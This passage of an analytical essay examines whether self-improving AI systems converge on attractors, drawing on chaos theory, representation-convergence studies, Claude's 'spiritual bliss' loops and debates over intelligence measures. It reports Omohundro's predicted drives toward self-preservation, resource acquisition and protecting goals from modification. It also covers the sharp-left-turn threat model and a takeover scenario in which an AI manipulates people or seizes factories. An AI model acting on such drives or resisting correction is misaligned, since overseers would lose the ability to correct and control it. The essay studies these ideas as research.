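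Omohundro's predictions about behaviour are easier to check. He expected self-improving systems to have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claimed that such drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", which implies a very wide basin of attraction. But it defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could change the rule and therefore where a system ends up.

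His argument does not imply that goals converge. According to a summary on his site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though some exceptional ones will want to change them. A system that protects its goal keeps whichever goal it has, like G in the example. This protection makes disturbances to the goal rarer but does not undo them, because a system whose goal was altered would then protect the altered one.

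### Soares's attractor well

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares borrowed a term from dynamical systems, writing that "good capabilities form something like an attractor well". He argued that many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He thought these lessons share a simple underlying logical structure, much as every case of counting apples follows the laws of arithmetic.

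Soares added that the well has a free parameter, the AI's goal. He saw no comparably strong pull towards the goals its developers want. He therefore expected a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while its training no longer keeps its goals in line. In the two-equation example, this corresponds to A rising while G stays wherever training left it.

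He also wrote that he was not talking about recursive self-improvement, which he considered only one way for a sharp left turn to happen. He mainly had in mind ordinary training, or natural selection, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Anyone who cites him for the view that self-improving software converges has to add an argument that systems learn the same things by modifying themselves.

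Human evolution is the only completed example Soares had, and it is weak evidence of how wide the basin is. Natural selection worked on millions of species, and one lineage built rockets. The others may have been heading the same way more slowly, or most of them may have been in other basins.

Victoria Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated the argument into claims that can be true or false independently:

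- Capabilities generalise to many domains. Two optional additions are that they all do so at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump.
- Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition.
- People cannot intervene in time, because they don't notice or because they notice and make too little progress.

Only the first of these resembles an attractor claim. The argument for it is that general intelligence has a core, a most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions. Krakovna and colleagues labelled any description of that core as speculation. Under their post, one person suggested stating more clearly that people are likely to find and build such a design, as well as that it is possible. If it were only possible, the design could be a fixed point, like the top of the upturned bowl, without being an attractor.

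People also disagree about whether goals lack an attractor of their own. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. In the example, supervision would add a term that pushes G back towards the value people chose, so G would have an attractor for as long as the supervision worked.

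### Ceilings that stop different systems at different heights

Ord observes that people discussing self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that it ends only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. He lists six kinds of ceiling, most of them below those limits. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

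| Ceiling | When two systems would share it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself: even an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game | Always |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | If they control similar amounts of matter and energy |
| The kind of hardware, such as silicon chips | If neither finds a better kind |
| The kind of algorithm, such as neural networks | If neither finds a better kind |
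| Training data: little of it covers context or things that are hard to put into words | If they can collect the same data |
| Limitations of the starting AI | If they started out alike |

A system stops improving at the lowest ceiling it cannot remove. Two systems in the same data centre could therefore stop at different levels if one had worked out a better kind of algorithm. Ord raises this as a reason to doubt that all intelligence explosions must end at the same level.

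A small change to the logistic equation gives two possible endings:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/10)(1 − A/100)(1 − A/1,000)

Below 10, all three brackets are positive, so A rises. Between 10 and 100, the first bracket is negative, so A falls back to 10. Between 100 and 1,000, two brackets are negative, so their product is positive and A rises to 1,000. Above 1,000, all three are negative, so A falls back to 1,000. Both 10 and 1,000 are attractors, and 100 is the boundary between their basins, so a system that starts at 99 ends at 10 and one that starts at 101 ends at 1,000.

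The lower attractor could stand for the best possible neural network, and the edge for the ability a system needs to invent something better. The equation unrealistically lets a system get worse, whereas developers keep the best version they have. A system that people pushed from 10 to 50 would stay at 50 instead of sliding back, but it would still be stuck.

How long a system stays stuck at the lower level also depends on luck. If it has a 5% chance each year of finding the better algorithm, it will probably find it within 14 years. Over a decade, such systems would seem to have different end states, but over a century nearly all of them would reach the higher level. A long enough search might also remove Ord's ceilings on hardware, algorithms and data.

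### Whether large models come to represent the world alike

There is little direct evidence about end states, but researchers can study whether today's models are becoming more alike. A model converts each image or sentence into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported this trend even between models trained on images and models trained on text.

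The individual numbers in two models' representations mean different things, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes each input, finds the ten inputs closest to it in each model, and counts how many appear on both lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger models score higher on some of these similarity measures even when their representations have nothing in common. One reason is that bigger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance similarity. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match,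 and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a sentence about a bridge, and recalculated the score many times. They then set zero at the score that shuffled data reach only about 5% of the time. If that score is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2, and a raw score of 0.4 becomes zero. They applied the same correction to the best match over all layers.

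They then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (whole pattern) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (whole shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
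| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models therefore agree more about which inputs are neighbours, though not about how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to this local agreement, and a further test with video models showed the same pattern. With 1,024 inputs, chance agreement on neighbours is only about 1%, whatever the size of the model, so this result is harder to attribute to chance.

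Researchers still disagree about global convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of pretrained models and thousands of runs of simplified ones, and showed that correcting for the choice of the best match over layers can itself remove the trend. They conclude that the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

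Researchers agree even less about what the representations converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including with the human brain, overwhelming, but reports no consensus on the endpoint. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the convergence hypothesis. If brains share the ideal representation, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brain activity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation, and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

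Even the strongest version of the finding doesn't show that self-improving systems have an attractor. People trained these models with similar methods and on overlapping data, so the models may be alike for the same reason that two students who read the same encyclopaedia will sort animals in much the same way. Most of the studies compare finished models and don't disturb one to see whether it returns. Most also use still images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored models that predict the results of actions, which an agent needs. Models with the same map of neighbours can also differ in ability, just as the two students could still get very different marks in biology.

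### Loops that return to the same text

Researchers have observed something much closer to an attractor when a model repeatedly processes its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording settled into a cycle of two, with each version resembling the one from two rounds before, although the researchers had expected it to wander.

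Wang and colleagues scored this two-round cycle from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. On paraphrasing, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32 on the same scale. The researchers think the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, so the old version is always a good paraphrase of the new one. Other reversible tasks also produced the cycle, including translation back and forth (0.87) and polishing a text (0.86).

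Unlike the studies of representations, this one included disturbances. After every round, Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text.

| Change after each round | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

The cycle weakened but survived. It also survived when the instructions changed at random or the text passed among four different models, which suggests that the models share a basin of attraction. Asking for more varied grammar reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67. When the model was also shown the previous version and asked for something different from both that and the current one, it settled into a cycle of three.

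The procedure made the texts more likely to settle into a cycle, because each round generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. Choosing among them at random weakened the cycle. The models are also old, and Wang and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. Most importantly, the loops ended in the same kind of way but not in the same place. A sentence about the American Senate settled into two ways of talking about the Senate, and another sentence would settle into its own pair.

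The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 such conversations, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

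Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to do it. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed the same path, from consciousness through gratitude to something like bliss. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific and sometimes harmful task in those tests. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material appeared.

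Nobody has fully explained the pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to AI image generators that repeatedly copy their own pictures until the result is a caricature. A small bias in each reply could be enough to cause it. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies.

Later Claude models often ended up on different topics, even in nearly the same set-up. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers several models, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). Mythos Preview talked most often about uncertainty, and according to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of its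 conversations ended in coherent loops about the exchange instead of in bliss. For Opus 4, consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of conversations, well below the 2025 figure, possibly because the earlier count included any conversation that explored the subject.

In all these experiments only the text changed, because the loops gave the models no way to improve. Claude was no better at mathematics after 30 turns of expressing gratitude, and Qwen was no better at paraphrasing after 15 rounds. The experiments show that loops built from language models can have attractors, and that researchers can find them by disturbing the loop, but these attractors are recurring patterns in text rather than levels of capability.

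### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could test the attractor claim directly by running the same self-improvement loop on ten agents with different language models, training data and scaffolds. Each agent would get the same computing budget and the same tests to improve against. Suppose the agents began by solving between 20% and 60% of a separate set of tasks. If they all finished near 75%, that would support the claim. If they finished between 45% and 90%, in roughly their original order, the starting system would have determined the result.

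The separate tasks would have to be hard enough that no agent scored near 100%. The agents could not share code or train on one another's output, since copying also produces agreement. Their underlying language models would also have to differ and be able to change. Agents that rewrite only their scaffolds are much cheaper to run, but ten of them built on one fixed model might stop improving at the same point because that model limits them all.

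Once the agents had levelled off, the researchers could undo some of each agent's improvements and let the loop continue. If the agents had reached an attractor, they should regain the lost ability, though perhaps in a different way. The researchers could also start the agents with different goals and measure goals separately from abilities, since Soares's argument implies that abilities will converge but goals will not.

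Even if ten self-improving systems ended in the same place, that would not establish a wide basin of attraction. If a quarter of all possible starting systems led somewhere else, ten chosen at random would still all reach the same place about 6% of the time. The ten would also not be a random sample, because researchers can only start from designs that somebody has already thought of.

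## What chaos theory does and does not imply

A chaotic system stays within a limited range forever without settling down or repeating itself, so its attractor is neither a point nor a repeating cycle. Tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Writers on AI have used chaos to argue that even unlimited intelligence would hit a low ceiling on some tasks, and that intelligence arises on the border between order and disorder. Chaos could also make progress erratic near a ceiling.

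### What counts as chaos

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that rounding off the starting numbers in a three-equation model of air currents could completely change its later behavior. The model had no randomness, so running it again from exactly the same numbers would have produced the same history. Chaotic systems are unpredictable, even when the rule is known, because nobody knows the starting state exactly.

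Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic. If one person invests £1,000 and another invests £1,001 at the same interest rate, the gap in pounds grows exponentially, but the second investment is always 0.1% larger. A chaotic system has a limited range, so a growing forecast error eventually becomes as large as that range, and the forecast is then no better than a typical state picked at random.

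People also use "chaotic" for a system close to a threshold, such as Fermi's pile, where a tiny change in k decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. But that outcome is easy to predict once we know which side of the threshold the system is on. Measuring k twice as precisely halves the range of values that leave the outcome in doubt. In a chaotic system, measuring the starting state twice as precisely extends the forecast by only a short, fixed time.

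An equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) can't be chaotic. At each level, A can move in only one direction, so it can never rise past a level and later fall back through it. This rules out chaos in smooth, single-quantity models of self-improvement. A smooth system without delays needs at least three quantities for chaos, as in Lorenz's model, but a system that changes in steps can be chaotic with only one.

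### How far ahead anyone can predict

The Lyapunov time, τ, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An initial error δ₀ therefore grows to δ₀e^(t/τ) after time t. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = τ ln(Δ/δ₀)

A measurement a million times as precise adds τ ln(1,000,000), which is about 14 Lyapunov times. The next million-fold improvement adds only another 14.

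In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) used this logarithm to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system. Their main example is the weather, which simulations predict less accurately than historical averages do beyond about ten days. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and they guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while further improvement has become exponentially harder.

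*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a simpler case, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a small distance of d centimetres, the angle of the surface where it hits the disk changes by at least d/2 radians. The direction of the rebound changes by twice that angle. Over the 5 cm or more to the next disk, the shift grows to at least 5d, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. The table shows how many bounces it takes for different initial errors to grow to the radius of a disk.

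| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit on precision is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow its position to be known more than ten million times more precisely. But this extra precision raises the number of predictable bounces only to about 22.

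### Steering without a long forecast

Good pinball players can keep the ball going past 12 bounces because, Heninger explains, they catch it with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, avoiding the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger thinks this shows that people have to work around chaos. His critics reply that if working around it allows almost unlimited scores, the 12-bounce limit is a poor guide to skill.

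One commenter argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and correct its path to within 1 mm. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next bounce, and the next nudge would reduce it to 1 mm again. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely, although without the nudges the player could predict fewer than two bounces ahead. The commenter's real example was the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Fast controllers hold it in place even though it is extremely chaotic.

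AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, provided the controller acts faster than the Lyapunov time. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts that time at typically less than a second for chaos in neurons. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI couldn't use one to test which argument would persuade that person next week. However, in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader pointed out that human manipulators already succeed without simulating anyone's neurons. Another added that steering a chaotic system requires continual intervention, because the system stops following the plan once the controller loses contact.

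Chaos theory does rule out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through too many chaotic systems. But an AI could look for a way to gain control of a factory that didn't depend on such a chain.

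How much this limits an AI depends on how many predictable routes remain. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that people also live in a chaotic world and still make plans that work. Chaos would keep AI near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and the argument from chaos gives no reason to think they have. AI Impacts itself doubts a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence on long-term goals. It agrees that each increase in intelligence may help less when the future is chaotic, but thinks a more intelligent system would still have an advantage.

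Claims that AI can already forecast chaotic systems far beyond the Lyapunov time should be treated with caution. *How chaotic is chaos?*, a critique of such claims in scientific machine learning, explains that even a tiny region of a chaotic attractor contains starting points that lead to almost every possible later state. A simulated path can therefore look realistic without matching what the real system will do. It may still get the averages right. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable, though in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

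The prediction horizon of chaotic systems limits what an AI could do with its abilities more than it limits how fast the AI could improve itself. An AI that rewrites a program to run faster can test the result within minutes, so it doesn't need long-range forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather.

### Overshooting a ceiling

Chaos can enter the growth equations themselves when improvement comes in large steps. The logistic equation in discrete rounds is

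A_(n+1) = A_n + kA_n(1 − A_n/K)

This is a form of the logistic map, which biologists use for animals that breed once a year. The ceiling K is still a fixed point, and its stability depends on k. When A is close to K, each round multiplies the gap between them by about 1 − k. At k = 0.5, the gap halves each round and A approaches K smoothly. At k = 1.5, A overshoots K, but by only half the previous gap, so it still settles at K. Above k = 2, each overshoot near K is larger than the gap before it, so A never settles there.

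When k is just above 2, A alternates between a high value and a low one. At about k = 2.45 this becomes a cycle of four values, and as k rises further the cycle doubles to eight and so on, with the doublings coming closer together. Chaos begins at about k = 2.57, though some narrow ranges above that produce regular cycles again. Above k = 3, the equation can make A negative and no longer makes sense as a model. The table uses K = 100, and its last two columns have the same k but starting values that differ by 1%.

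| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 2.3 | k = 2.8 | k = 2.8, starting 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 79.6 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 116.9 | 101.7 | 100.6 |
| 6 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 89.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 91.0 | 118.2 | 128.8 | 117.9 |
| 10 | 95.1 | 68.8 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| 11 | 97.4 | 118.2 | 77.6 | 126.6 |
| 12 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 126.3 | 32.3 |

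The values in both k = 2.8 columns are almost at the ceiling after two rounds, but by round 12 one is nearly four times as high as the other. A forecaster who saw only the first two rounds would wrongly expect both to level off smoothly.

When A is far below the ceiling K, each round multiplies it by about 1 + k. Lasting oscillation therefore requires this factor to be at least 3, and chaos requires at least 3.57. Such jumps are conceivable if a company releases one much better system a year. But A must also be able to rise above K and then fall, as an animal population does when it outgrows its food supply. A cannot exceed K if K is a physical limit, and A need not fall if it measures the ability of the best available software, because developers can keep the old version when a new one is worse.

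Oscillation is more plausible when a company can exceed a limit for a while and suffer the consequences later. For example, it might add code faster than anyone can maintain it, or buy chips faster than its revenue can support and then have to cut back. Research capacity could rise and fall in either case, though nobody has shown that it would do so chaotically.

The value of k can't be read off AI data, because it depends on what counts as a round. Suppose software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. With monthly rounds, k is 0.21 and growth levels off smoothly. With six-month rounds, k is 2.16 and growth oscillates. With yearly rounds, k is 9 and the equation breaks down. The growth data are the same in all three cases, and they don't show how long a round is when thousands of teams work at once.

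The value of k also depends on the measure of capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 16 points. If the index started the year at 150 points, that gain would raise it by 11%, and k with yearly rounds would be 0.11 instead of 9.

Early growth also gives little information about what happens near the ceiling. If the bracket in the equation were 1 − (A/K)² instead of 1 − A/K, growth far below K would look almost the same, but oscillation would begin at k = 1 instead of k = 2. The logistic map therefore shows that a ceiling doesn't guarantee a smooth plateau, but it can't predict how AI progress will behave when it reaches one.

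### Computing at the edge of chaos

The logistic map has also contributed to the idea that complex computation happens near the onset of chaos. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1993), in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, describe a finding by Crutchfield and Young that the map's output abruptly becomes harder to describe at that point, requiring a more powerful class of formal grammar.

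Most of the work on the idea uses cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some rules quickly make every cell the same or produce a repeating pattern, others produce patterns that look random, and a few produce long-lived structures that move and collide.

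Christopher Langton proposed in 1990 that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie between ordered and chaotic rules. Computation needs both memory and communication, and he expected patterns to last longest and information to travel furthest near the transition from order to chaos. He measured the share of 1s in a rule's table of outputs to locate this transition. As the share rose from zero to a half, typical behaviour went from fixed to repeating, then complex, then chaotic.

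Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving rules to turn every cell to 1 if the row began with more 1s than 0s, and every cell to 0 otherwise. This is hard because each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of three neighbours on either side, while the correct answer depends on the whole row. After 100 generations, the rules had clustered where the share of 1s was near the two transitions to chaos, at about 0.25 and 0.80. Packard took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos.

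Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment and got very different results. They argued that Packard's conclusion also conflicts with the mathematics of the task. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row should reverse the answer. A rule that treats the two symbols alike must give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so exactly half its outputs are 1s. That proportion is in the middle of the region that counts as chaotic on Packard's measure, not at its edge. Yet the best-known hand-designed rule for the task, whose outputs are also exactly half 1s, usually settles into all 0s or all 1s.

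That example also illustrates the broader objection that the share of 1s describes the typical rule, but rules with the same share can behave very differently. In Langton's samples, the averages didn't show the sharp change that a true phase transition should produce, though later work found one in a class of automata with infinitely many states. These objections remove much of the original evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't show that complex computation never occurs near a transition.

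A separate question is whether a language model learns more from data of intermediate complexity. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of the small language model GPT-2 to predict different automata, then froze most of each model and tested it on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on more complex automata generally did better, but some trained on chaotic rules did worse on the harder puzzles and on chess. The researchers concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity.

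The evidence for a decline beyond that point is weak, because it comes from only a few rules, and chaotic rules did well on average. Zhang, Patel and colleagues suggest that the chaotic data may have been too random to predict. But the rule determines each row exactly from the one before, so a model that learned the rule could predict the next row, however chaotic the pattern looked. They also cite *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* in support of the hypothesis, but that paper rejected the experiment that had seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

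In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the best level of complexity for a model's initial training data depended on what the model was trained on next. They first trained models of up to 3 billion parameters briefly on data from automata whose rules were small random neural networks, then trained them as usual on text or code. They measured the complexity of the automaton data by how much it could be compressed. Models later trained on code gained most from automaton data that compressed to 30–40% of its original size, while models later trained on web text gained most from data that stayed above 50%. Both optima were close to the complexity of the later training data, since code compresses to about 32% and web text to 60–70%.

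This suggests matching the data to the task instead of looking for a universal edge of chaos. Neither experiment measured whether a model's own dynamics were near chaos, or whether being near chaos would make its capability grow faster. The edge-of-chaos hypothesis therefore gives forecasters no reason to expect runaway growth or a plateau.

The automata may still be useful to a self-improvement loop as a source of training data that nobody has to write. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a model first on data from automata reduced a standard measure of prediction error by up to 6%. For this first stage, 164 million tokens (units of data) from automata worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was much smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

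## Objections to using these equations for intelligence

Chalmers's version of the runaway argument assumes that every system has an intelligence value, written as A in the equations. Critics object to this assumption, to predicting a curve's future from its past, and to treating everything that affects progress as a function of A. These objections would apply no matter how strong the feedback is.

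### One history on several scales

AI researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. Most measure the share of tasks a system can do. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks, which means dividing its capability by the data and computing power it used. Ord points out that people who agreed on this would still have to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in writing, and another scores 70 and 75. The second is ahead if the subjects count equally, but the first is ahead if mathematics counts double.

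Even if people agreed on how to rank intelligence, they could still disagree about the size of the gaps between ranks. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows the progress of a program that gains 100 Elo points a year against an opponent that never changes, ignoring draws.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
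| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, while the share of games won levels off. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds. So when a paper contrasts linear progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may come from the choice of scale.

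The same happens in the growth equations. Let B be the logarithm of A. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A grows doubly exponentially, B grows only exponentially, so growth can be super-exponential on one scale and not on the other. Even squaring A changes the growth exponent. If dA/dt = kA² and C = A², then

dC/dt = 2A × kA² = 2kC^1.5

and an exponent of 2 has become 1.5.

Ord replies that a singularity survives many such changes of measure. For example, if A follows a p = 2 curve that starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 10, it reaches 10 in year 9, 100 in year 9.9 and 1,000 in year 9.99. Its base-10 logarithm rises much less steeply, reaching 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every level before year 10. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other always has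 one at the same time.

This is less conclusive than it seems, because hardly anyone expects a real system to reach the singularity. A five-year forecast concerns the finite part of the curve, whose shape does depend on the scale. Economists avoid part of the problem by using A for the efficiency of software, which has a natural unit, the computing power saved. But Ord notes that they are then modelling an explosion in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

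### Infinities that come from the measure

If two measures are not similar, one can have a singularity where the other has none. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing escapes. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used. They call it a coordinate singularity, to distinguish it from the singularity at the centre of the black hole, which no change of coordinates removes.

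Ord thinks some measures of AI could produce coordinate singularities. His example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
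| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column is an exact p = 2 hyperbola. In year 10 the system merely stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind, but a plot of that column alone would show an explosion.

METR's time horizon is a similar measure. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It also reports an 80% horizon. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon would be about 0.69 times its mean time between failures. Halving the failure rate would double the horizon, and eliminating failures would make it infinite.

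Ord argues that an infinite horizon would show perfect reliability on the kind of task in the benchmark and little else. The system might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning from experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that a rising horizon would shorten the rounds of improvement, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

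METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest.

Whether a forecast looks accurate can also depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, implied an 80% horizon of around 11 hours by July 2026. Naam's conversion of benchmark scores gives 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, up from four for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was close by that measure. But the forecast was 44 times the 15 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks. The tasks differ, but OpenAI's figure seems more relevant to whether AI can take over AI research.

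### Curves that fit the past

Even with an agreed measure, forecasters have data for only part of the curve. Suppose one loop always follows dA/dt = A², while another follows it until A reaches 1,000 and then switches to dA/dt = 1,000A. Their data are identical up to that point, but then the first becomes infinite within a thousandth of a unit of time, while the second grows exponentially forever. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f. He would count a growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know whether the exponent was changing and how much further the generation time could fall.

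Von Foerster's 1960 hyperbola for world population, with its singularity on 13 November 2026, has now run its full course. The equation for the population in year t was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The table compares it with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
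| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The curve required the population growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked slightly above 2% in the 1960s and fell below the required rate during the 1970s. But the population was already above the curve by then and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the curve still held for about 20 years after growth fell below the required rate.

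The economist Michael Kremer later explained the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which more people meant more inventors, whose technology let the land support more people. That loop broke when families began to have fewer children as child mortality fell, incomes and schooling rose, and contraception spread. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to faster population growth. When the date of the singularity arrived, the world had a little over eight billion people. Von Foerster and his colleagues could not have predicted from the earlier data when families would start having fewer children. The margin of error on a fitted date covers uncertainty about the equation's constants, but not the possibility that the equation will stop applying.

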